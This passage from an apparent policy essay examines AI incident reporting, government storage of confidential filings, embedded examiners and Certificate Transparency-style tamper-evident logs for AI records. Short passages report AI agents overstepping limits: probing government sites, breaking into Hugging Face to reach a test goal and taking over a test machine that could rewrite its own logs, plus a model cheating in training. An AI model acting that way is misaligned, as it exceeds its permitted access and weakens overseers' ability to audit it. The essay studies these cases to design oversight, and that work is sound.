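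Companies tend to disclose attacks that they think will come out anyway. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compares attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share values fell by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, and by only 0.7 per cent for a disclosed one. The difference partly reflects investors' anger at concealment, but the study explains it mainly by managers withholding the more severe attacks. It estimates that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40 per cent chance that it took place. A theft of weights would be about as severe as an attack on an AI company can be, and investors would have little reason to suspect it.

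Warnings about stolen weights are also harder to act on quickly than warnings about stolen data. A person whose details are in a breach can freeze her credit in a few minutes, but a hospital cannot replace its software that fast. The warnings are easier to deliver, though, because the second stage of the ladder involves a few dozen companies with security staff, while a breach law has to reach millions of people who mostly ignore letters.

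### Thefts that nobody notices

All these duties apply only after somebody notices a compromise, and the most patient attackers can go unnoticed for years. A reporting duty can even discourage developers from looking, because a developer that does not look has nothing to report. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a formal finding, but it can still avoid learning the facts.

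Lawmakers could also require that when one developer reports a suspected intrusion, the others check their own records for the same method within, say, two weeks. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins through such a search, prompted by OpenAI's incident. Sharing reports also makes each developer more likely to detect an intruder. If one intruder targets five developers and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing him, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). A warning would then prompt the others, who might otherwise never find out, to look. The 83 per cent figure is too high if the developers have the same blind spots, as companies that buy the same security software may.

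Members of the public can also report incidents through California's and New York's systems, and the EU Code requires signatories to check police reports, news and social media for incidents involving their models. These measures would quickly catch weights shared as a torrent. They would not help if a spy agency kept its copy to itself, and no reporting law is likely to.

### When reporting costs more than silence

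A developer that reports a theft can expect lawsuits, hard questions from customers and possibly a fine. British Airways reported a breach to the UK's data regulator in September 2018, and two years later the regulator fined the airline £20 million. The fine was for the poor security that had allowed the breach, not for reporting it, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the fine followed the report.

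In an invented example, news of a theft would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and a concealed theft has a 20 per cent chance of coming out. The expected cost of concealment is then 20 per cent of the sum of $50 million and the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million a violation, which Anthropic earns in about 16 minutes at its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026. BillTrack50 (2026) gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

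The EU's maximum fine for these providers is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, 3 per cent is $60 million, which is still too little if concealment works four times out of five. If the chance of exposure rose to half, $60 million would be just enough, since half of $110 million is $55 million. Protecting employees who speak up may therefore deter concealment as much as raising fines. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who disclose a substantial danger to public safety. That protection should cover disclosing an unreported theft if the employee reasonably believes it posed a catastrophic risk.

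Protecting those who report promptly makes reporting less risky. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure gives firmer protection by preventing regulators from basing enforcement on information they have only because the company reported it. Regulators can still act on what they find themselves. Aviation has gone further since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the programme excludes accidents and crimes.

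Full immunity for developers that report a compromise of their weights would be a mistake, because a developer could neglect its security and escape punishment by reporting promptly. Under a better rule, the developer's own report could not be used as evidence against it, a prompt report would reduce any fine for weak security by a fixed share, and concealment would multiply the fine. Prosecutors can also pursue individuals. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, over his part in hiding a breach that exposed the data of 57 million people. Such cases probably influence security chiefs more than company fines do.

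### Early notice and the market for stolen weights

After a public notice on day 7, criminals and intelligence services would know that someone had stolen a leading model and might sell it. The thief would also learn that investigators had detected him, and he might hurry to copy the file elsewhere or post it out of spite. For this reason, many US breach laws let the police ask a company to delay its letters to customers. The danger is greatest when the thief is a criminal looking for a buyer, because a state agency that stole the model for its own use would not want to sell it.

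The ladder deals with this by keeping the first two stages confidential and requiring public notice only once the weights are public anyway. But in the invented case, this means the hospital's managers hear nothing until day 40 unless their software supplier is among the selected defenders. A supplier can still give them some protection earlier by sending out an urgent patch and recommending that they install it within a week, without explaining that somebody has stolen a model that can find the flaw. Software companies already withhold the details of flaws for similar reasons, as Mozilla does with its bug reports.

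Secrecy also benefits a developer that wants to hide the theft from the public, so it needs a time limit. A statute could require public notice 90 days after confirmed copying, with extensions only if a judge agrees that an investigation needs them. The secret may not last that long. By the second stage, several rival developers, a government agency, dozens of cloud companies and a group of defenders all know about the theft, and any of them could reveal it by accident or have the notice stolen. Because the first two stages depend on secrecy, a statute should require the developer to have its public notice ready on the day it sends the confidential ones, and to publish it as soon as the news gets out.

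## Confidential filings held in government systems

When an AI developer complies with a reporting law, its confidential filings are stored on government computers, which can also be hacked. Since 2016, intruders have broken into at least two US government systems that held companies' confidential filings. The intruders in one case traded on the information they found, and those in the other may have accessed chemical plants' security plans.

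### Unpublished earnings in EDGAR

Companies use EDGAR to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They write nearly all of these documents for the public, but they also used EDGAR to send test filings, to check that a document had the right format. Some of these tests were worth stealing because they contained real results that the company had not yet announced.

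In 2016 intruders exploited a software flaw in the part of EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, that handled test filings. In one case, according to US prosecutors, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 pm on 19 May and the intruders stole it six minutes later. An accomplice then bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4.02 pm, half an hour after the upload, the company announced that it expected record earnings, and by the end of the next day the group had sold its shares for a profit of more than $270,000. In January 2019 the SEC accused nine defendants of trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and making at least $4.1 million.

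The SEC patched the flaw soon after finding it but did not understand what the intruders had done. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, heard about the intrusion in August 2017 and told the public on 20 September, in a long statement about cybersecurity that Law360 criticised for burying the news. Commissioner Piwowar (2017) wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he too had only just learned of it. Clayton first believed that the intruders had reached no personal data, but according to The Hedge Fund Journal, further analysis found the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people in a test filing they had opened. Clayton later told Congress that internal deficiencies had delayed the SEC in recognising the intrusion and its scope, according to Financial Planning's *SEC outlines cybersecurity changes after probe of EDGAR hack*.

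Afterwards the SEC reduced what it held. In April 2018 it removed requests for social security numbers and birth dates from a number of its forms. In 2019 it told investment funds to keep their monthly lists of holdings in their own records and to file them only after the end of each quarter, partly to limit the sensitive data it stored. This meant the SEC saw the holdings later, so in 2024 it voted to return to monthly filing.

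### Security plans of chemical plants

CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, ran a programme to stop terrorists from exploiting sites that held dangerous chemicals. The sites filed information through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, they reported how much of each chemical they held, how they stored it, the weak points in their security, and the fences, locks and alarms meant to address them. They also submitted the names and birth dates of people seeking access to restricted areas, so that the government could check them for terrorist ties.

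On 23 January 2024 an intruder broke into an Ivanti remote-access device that served CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same product against known flaws. The intruder installed a hidden program for running commands and used it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. The agency had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys out of reach of this kind of access.

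In letters dated 20 June 2024, CISA (2024) warned the chemical sites that the intruder might have had access to their surveys, vulnerability assessments and security plans. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA had confirmed in March, after a news report, that it had taken two systems offline. The sites waited almost five months after the intrusion for a full warning, far longer than AI laws give developers to report an incident.

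CISA took the tool offline, isolated it from the rest of the network, and offered 18 months of identity protection to the people whose names the sites had submitted. The notification describes no change to what the agency collects, but the agency had little reason to make one because Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. Six months after the lapse, the tool still held personal records going back to December 2015.

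### OpenAI's agents at government sites

In 2026, OpenAI's agents "attempted to get information" from dozens of institutions, according to the Indian Express editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*. They included the SEC and the service that reports statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The editorial calls the incidents break-ins, but the words it quotes describe attempts, and it describes the immediate damage as limited. The Medicare statistics service probably holds totals rather than patients' records.

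The newspaper is more worried that the governments failed to detect the agents. If that is right, the SEC was slow to understand the 2016 intrusion and missed the agents' attempts ten years later. Agents could also have a reason to look for AI filings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to achieve the goal of a test, and a filing that describes how a regulator tests models could be just as useful to them.

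### What AI developers send

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, but hackers could still steal them. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they keep the unredacted text for five years.

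Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office their full safety framework. When they launch a model, they also submit a report on its abilities, test results, remaining risks and safeguards, including how they protect its weights. The AI Act requires officials to keep this information confidential, but the AI Office could end up with detailed descriptions of several leading developers' defences in one place.

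The US framework for voluntary 30-day reviews, under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, gives the government access to the model itself. De Mooy writes that a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop the framework, that the White House intends to keep it secret, and that the administration reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders can't see what the testers record, but their results would naturally include the worst things each model can do. The government has to guard those results, and also the weights if the testers take a copy of the model instead of testing it through the developer's service.

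MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would make AI reviews mandatory and require developers to give the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

### Sorting the contents by harm

A filing can contain both a public phone number and a sentence that would help someone build a weapon. A regulator that gives the whole document one level of protection will overprotect the phone number or underprotect the sentence.

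| If it leaks | Examples | When the harm ends |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Name of the responsible officer, kinds of test, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards | No harm to begin with |
| Commercially costly | Release dates, training methods, the share of research that AI agents do | On release day for a date, after years for a method |
| Dangerous | Requests that get past the safeguards, plans of the network that holds the weights, the triggers of the monitoring system | When the developer repairs or replaces the item |

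Much of the harmless material is already public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI-testing non-profit METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, governments in the US and abroad increasingly agree that developers should publish such policies. De Mooy notes that US export rules have long combined published thresholds with classified methods of assessment, so a company can tell whether a rule applies to it without learning how the government tests. She would classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

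Time limits on confidentiality matter as much as the categories of information covered. The earnings reports in EDGAR were valuable for only half an hour. A chemical plant's security plan stays useful to an attacker until the plant changes its security. Most of the dangerous material in AI filings falls between these two. Information about a safeguard stays useful for days or weeks, and information about a network for months.

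### One filing under four designs

Suppose a developer sends a regulator a quarterly report with five items. The table shows what an intruder in the regulator's system would find under each of four designs.

| Item in the report | Collect less | Delete on a schedule | Write for publication | Read at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards blocked 397 of 400 test requests about biological weapons | The result | The result | The result, already public | The result, in the examiners' findings |
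| Wording of the three requests that got through, two of which still work | Nothing | The wording, until the repair | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI agents ran 35 per cent of the quarter's experiments | "25 to 50 per cent" | The figure, for a year | An average for all developers | Nothing |
| The next model is due on 12 May | The date | The date, until 12 May | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network diagram and the names of 212 staff who can reach the weights | The number 212 | Both, until the next report | The number 212 | Nothing |

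Collecting less is the simplest design, and it protects against every kind of intruder, including one who has been in the system for years. But the regulator has to know in advance what it will need. If it collects only the number of test failures, it cannot repeat the tests or see whether two developers have the same flaw. It may also be unable to warn people after a breach. In the chemical programme, CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so after the intrusion it had to ask the chemical sites to pass on the warning voluntarily. A law that limits what an agency collects should therefore require the company that sends the data to deliver any warning.

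Scheduled deletion keeps the detail available while officials need it. If five developers each file four reports a year, a regulator that keeps everything has 100 reports after five years, while one that deletes each report when the same developer files its next has five. Those five are the newest, so they are the most likely to describe weaknesses that can still be exploited, and an intruder who stays in the system for a year can copy all 20 reports as they arrive. Deletion would have worked well for CISA, which still held vetting records after the programme had ended. Federal law allows US agencies to delete records only on an approved schedule, which must also cover backups.

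### Filings written for publication

A public filing cannot leak, but a company's lawyers may remove everything of interest before it is published. METR (2025) has released an example safety framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warns that it does not consider the example state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could fill in the blanks, publish the result and reveal very little about its own models.

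Annual reports on EDGAR, the US government's public database of company filings, contain both vague and precise disclosures. The risk sections often consist of standard phrases that would suit any firm in the industry. The accounts are precise because the rules define each number, an outside auditor checks it, and executives can go to prison for falsifying it. A publishable AI filing is therefore likely to be useful if the law asks for defined numbers, such as the 397 of 400 in the sample report, and likely to be empty if it asks for a description of the company's approach.

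Even when the numbers are defined, somebody has to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with contributors from more than a dozen universities, institutes and companies, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The check can be small. If a developer had misreported 20 of its 400 test results, an examiner who repeated 20 tests chosen at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one misreported result.

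Developers can also use numbers to describe a weakness without revealing how to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each technique from zero to three on how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. In the sample report, the developer could publish the scores of the three successful requests and leave out their wording. The Forum advises against relying on the scale yet, and is taking comments until 21 December. The baseline also changes as models improve, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. Developers will also be scoring their own failures unless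 somebody else assigns the scores.

Publishing that two requests still work reveals to attackers that there is something to find. This does real but small harm, since people who attack these models already assume there is.

### Examiners who take no copies

The regulator could instead send people to read the dangerous material at the company and bring back only their conclusions. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation based on the same idea, which would give the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

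*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from the same month, would give this role to federal officials. A team of independent examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would check that the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft, and would deal only with national security, not business decisions. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons manufacturers' plants, and is modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell who would gain from it.

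Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, illustrates how this could work in *The Frontier Scenario*. The scenario's fictional company, Unicorn AI, hosts 10 to 12 federal examiners. They read internal test results and reports from staff who test the company's models by attacking them, and they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. Unicorn also sends the government confidential quarterly figures on how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners submit their own estimates for comparison.

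Neither plan alone would reduce what the government holds. The anonymous proposal leaves open whether examiners may take copies, and Unicorn's plan keeps confidential filings alongside its examiners. For inspections to replace filings, a law would have to require examiners to read the dangerous items on the company's machines and take away only their findings. Their notes would also have to leave out the sensitive details, since a careful summary of a network diagram is nearly as useful to an intruder as the diagram itself.

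The main benefit of a regulator not keeping copies of developers' documents is that one break-in can no longer expose every developer. Suppose five developers and the regulator each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of having these documents stolen. If the regulator holds copies, there is at least a 5 per cent chance each year that all five developers' documents leak. If it holds none, all five leak only when intruders succeed at every company, and the chance of that is about one in three million. The chance that at least one developer's documents leak falls only from 26 to 23 per cent, because the developers hold the originals either way. The real risks are less independent, since the companies share some software.

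Placing twelve examiners with full access at each of five developers would give attackers 60 more accounts to steal. The examiners should therefore pass the same checks as employees for each document, and they rarely need to be able to copy weights. Using examiners is also easier for the US, whose officials can work in a San Francisco office. To oversee American models, the EU would have to post staff abroad or rely on filings.

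### Whether examiners stay independent

People who share a building with a company for years may start to see things its way. Bank supervision, which both plans draw on, provides some evidence of this. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Private evaluators also have a financial reason to be deferential. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they get more work.

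Public employees don't depend on the company for their next contract, which is one reason to prefer them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private ones only once there is a market that can resist capture. A panel advising California's governor suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and that it license them and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress is considering, would instead have the largest developers retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted material, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The government licence helps, but the developer would still choose and presumably pay the verifier, and the material could also leak from the verifier's computers.

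Government examiners may still hope for a job at the company, which can pay far more than the state. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser OpenAI. Neither move was improper, but they show how small the field is. A law could make examiners wait a year or two before working for a company they had examined. It could also move them regularly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the inspectors it stations at power plants. Those inspectors stay at one site for at most seven years, which is probably too long for AI. Unicorn's story adds a separate team of specialists who test every developer's models and aren't stationed at any of them. This team finds a hacking ability that the company's own tests had missed.

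### Checking later without a copy

If examiners read a filing at the company and take no copies, the company could later lose or alter it. After a disaster, investigators might then be unable to establish what the developer knew and what the examiners saw. This is the strongest objection to reading on site, and it is a reason for the government to keep copies of the harmless and commercial parts of a filing, which would do less damage if they leaked.

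The law can require the company to preserve the original text of the dangerous parts. SB 53 already requires companies to keep unredacted text for five years, although that may be too short for a stolen model. The examiners can record the title, date and length of each document they read, and keep a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change. If the company cannot produce a matching document, a court could presume that the missing text was unfavourable to it. Investigators would then need the company's cooperation or a search warrant to see material that an agency with its own copy could open at once. That delay could matter in an emergency, so the examiners should have authority to send a dangerous item to the government immediately when lives are at risk. Anthropic's draft federal bill contains a narrow version of this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its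 Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

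## Certificate Transparency and records designed to be public

If an examiner keeps a fingerprint of a company's document, only the examiner can later prove that the company changed it. Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to website security, but makes the records public. Google's Chrome browser refuses website certificates issued since 30 April 2018 unless they appear in registers that anyone can search. The system grew out of a break-in at a Dutch company whose own records turned out to be useless as evidence.

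### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser or operating system has a list of authorities it trusts. Any authority on the list can normally sign for any site, so a single careless or hacked authority puts everyone at risk.

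DigiNotar was on those lists and also issued certificates for Dutch government services. According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on the break-in (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder got in through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. He moved to the office network and on 1 July reached the servers that issued certificates, which had no direct connection to the internet. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a type of device RAND would like to see used for weights. The module didn't protect the company, because anyone who controlled the servers could have it sign anything while a key was active. The intruder issued his first false certificate on 10 July.

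DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and told neither the public nor the government. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the news got out when someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning about the certificate and posted a message on a forum. The Dutch government learned of the breach on 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar detected it. By then an attacker had used a false google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

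Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder controlled the servers where DigiNotar stored its logs and had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Because nobody could reliably separate genuine certificates from false ones, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate that the affected authorities had issued. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, records that the company went bankrupt.

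### Public logs instead of private ones

Certificate Transparency requires a certificate authority to send each new certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the current version of the design. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has receipts from at least two logs. Site owners, or services that work for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

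The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they would have made the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate harder to use undetected. Google could have seen it almost at once if he had logged it, and browsers that check for receipts would have rejected it if he had not. Without the logs, it did not become public until 28 August, 49 days after he issued his first false certificate.

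The new rule works even if an intruder has taken over the authority, because the authority no longer controls the evidence. The only secrets the rule depends on are the keys that sign certificates and receipts, and their owners can replace those.

### What the logs exposed at Symantec

In September 2015 Google learned that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. SecurityWeek reports that the certificate came to light in the Certificate Transparency logs, which Chrome then required only for one premium type of certificate. Symantec said it had been testing, and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, a post on Google's security blog, that Google found several more in a few minutes using the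 logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first count had covered less than 1 per cent of the total.

Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to further questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

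Chrome penalized Symantec by rejecting its older certificates in April 2018 and nearly all the rest in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the certificates issued before June 2016 as the most at risk. Full logging began that month, which may be part of the reason, since outsiders could check the later certificates.

In Google's account of these events, no regulator took part. Browser makers could punish Symantec because a certificate authority's business depends on browsers accepting its certificates. They took more than a year to do it so that thousands of honest websites had time to switch. A regulator that cut off a large AI developer as punishment would face the same problem with the developer's customers.

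### Certificates that nobody was watching for

In 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, was found to have issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare internet address that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that the company missed them for over 18 months, even though Fina had logged them publicly. Cloudflare itself runs such logs and sells a service that monitors them. Its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it received so many alerts about its domain names that staff could not review them all by hand. Outsiders reported the problem twice through its reporting programme, and staff misjudged both reports.

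Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and calls their discovery lucky. Fina said it had issued them as an internal test. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did. Most software that looks up internet addresses does not check Certificate Transparency logs.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reported an earlier, more harmful case, in which somebody intercepted the encrypted connections of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted in Germany, for up to six months. The attacker had obtained several valid certificates for the service, and its operators noticed only when one expired. ValdikSS suspected a lawful police operation that the hosting companies had been forced to set up. According to a forum post, *Is Let's Encrypt really secure?*, the attacker's certificates were in the public logs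 throughout, but chat programs probably do not check the logs, and evidently nobody at the service did either.

### One hash for a whole log

A log that its operator could secretly edit would be little better than DigiNotar's. Certificate Transparency prevents secret edits with hashes, usually SHA-256. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

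A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. A log with eight entries starts with eight hashes. The software joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which leaves four, then repeats this until one is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One for each entry | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| One for each pair | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| One for each four | ABCD, EFGH |
| Root | ABCDEFGH |

The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing a single letter in entry 3 would change C, then CD, then ABCD and then the root. Anyone who wrote down the old root can detect the change.

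An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without revealing the other entries. To check entry 3, an outsider hashes the entry to get C, and the operator supplies D, AB and EFGH. The outsider combines C with D to get CD, AB with CD to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. The proof needs three hashes because the log has eight entries, and 2³ = 8. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so thirty hashes, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion.

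A consistency proof shows that a log has only had entries added, with none changed or removed. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of ABCD and EF. When the log has eight entries, the operator supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The outsider combines ABCD with EF and should get the old root. She then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH, which should give the new root. If the operator has altered entry 3, no value of ABCD will produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum length of such a proof, which is 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

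An operator could still cheat by keeping two trees and showing different roots to different visitors. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open. *Building a transparent keyserver*, an article by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, describes a remedy in which independent witnesses sign each root after checking that it is consistent with the earlier ones they have seen. An operator could then show two versions only if enough witnesses cooperated.

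### Committing to AI records without publishing them

An AI developer could keep its records in this kind of tree and publish only the root, perhaps every day. Publishing a hash to lock in a record's contents is called a commitment. For example, Anthropic has published hashes of unreported software flaws.

A hash alone is not enough to hide a short record. Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards blocked 397 of 400 test requests and publishes the hash of that score. There are only 401 possible scores, so anyone can hash all of them and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random number, to the record before hashing it, and keeps the salt private. When an examiner or a court challenges an entry, the developer hands over that entry, its salt and the inclusion proof, and the other entries stay hidden.

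The same method works for a count of running copies. A developer could commit to the number on each cluster every hour, which would make 8,760 entries a year per cluster. To check the count for 3 a.m. on 9 March, an inspector would need one number, one salt and fourteen hashes. The inspector could then compare the number with the cloud company's bill.

Training runs produce too much data for anyone to check in full. Under *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training done by an outside contractor, the contractor commits to its records at regular intervals and learns only afterwards which intervals the checkers will examine. A contractor that knew the choice in advance could do only those intervals honestly. If the contractor falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The scheme assumes that most of the checkers are honest,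 and it offers no privacy for the data they inspect.

Commitments would also be useful after a leak. The table assumes that the developer published its root before the events in the left-hand column.

| Event | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| After an accident, the developer changes a score of 360 to 397 | The new entry does not match the commitment |
| The developer deletes the entry | The hash is still in the tree, and the developer cannot produce a record to match it |
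| A thief publishes the real entry and its salt | The entry matches, so the developer cannot call it a forgery |
| A thief publishes a doctored entry | The entry does not match |
| A thief publishes the real entry without its salt | Nothing, unless the developer reveals the salt |

A developer may dislike the third row because a commitment makes a genuine leak harder to deny. But unlike a rule that relies on confidential filings, a rule that requires commitments keeps working after every record behind them has leaked.

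Several prototypes apply the idea to the actions of AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) models its log on Certificate Transparency and cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts what it records and can reveal one event at a time. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session and adds a trusted timestamp. It also cites work by Schneier and Kelsey on protecting log entries made before an intruder takes control of the machine. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine in the company's own test environment. If the machine had been sending the roots of its log to an outside witness, the agents could not have rewritten entries from before the takeover undetected, though they could have added false ones afterward.

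### Agreements between parties that distrust each other

If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. Cryptographic commitments help because each side can lock in its records now and later reveal only what a particular dispute requires.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *NovaFabric* cites a method that proves a model's test results without disclosing its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists such proofs among the tools for confidential audits, and describes confidential computing as highly applicable to international agreements.

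*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes data centres whose special chips produce verifiable records of most of what they do. Governments could use the records to check that nobody had trained a model above an agreed size, or that every model had reached a minimum score on safety tests. The records could also settle claims about a single incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat during training. If the chips were scarce, governments could reserve them for testing finished models. The paper suggests starting with occasional voluntary checks, which could grow into a treaty.

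Most of this does not yet exist in a form that two rival states could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the chip security that cloud companies sell and the security needed to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. It also describes training runs that could start only once every party had signed, and reports that nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear what should happen when a party doesn't answer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make faster development of verification technology one of seven priorities for the US, which suggests that they too think it is not ready.

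### Unchanged records can still be false

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. If the developer recorded a score of 397 when the true score was 360, the hash will still match the false record. A developer could also commit to five versions of a result and later reveal only the most flattering. A rule can prevent that by giving each test one numbered place in the tree, so that extra versions would be visible.

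Omissions are harder to prevent. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that it protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Certificate Transparency handles omissions well because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Google and others are now going further. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of certificate that consists mainly of an inclusion proof, so an authority cannot issue one without adding it to a public tree. Google plans to admit more authorities to the scheme in the third quarter of 2027.

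AI law could copy this by requiring a log entry before certain activities. A cloud company might refuse to start a training job on thousands of chips until the customer showed that it had logged the job. A thief could ignore the rule, and so could a developer that owned its data centres, so the developer would have to face inspections instead.

Certificate Transparency also benefits from domain owners' ability to recognise false entries, an advantage that AI records mostly lack. Google knew it had not asked Symantec for a certificate, so it could tell at once that the entry was false. Nobody outside an AI developer knows what a private test really scored. The most useful AI records to log are therefore those where somebody else holds matching information, such as chip rentals billed by a cloud company or tests run by an outside evaluator. For other records, the commitment only gives an examiner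 or a whistleblower a fixed version to compare with the facts.

Someone also has to check the logs. Cloudflare has the expertise and a direct interest, yet it missed twelve certificates for its own IP address, so a regulator with a few staff will miss things in the logs of five developers. A law that requires logs should also name and pay the people who monitor them, and test those people with an occasional false entry.

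### Keeping conversations and deleting them

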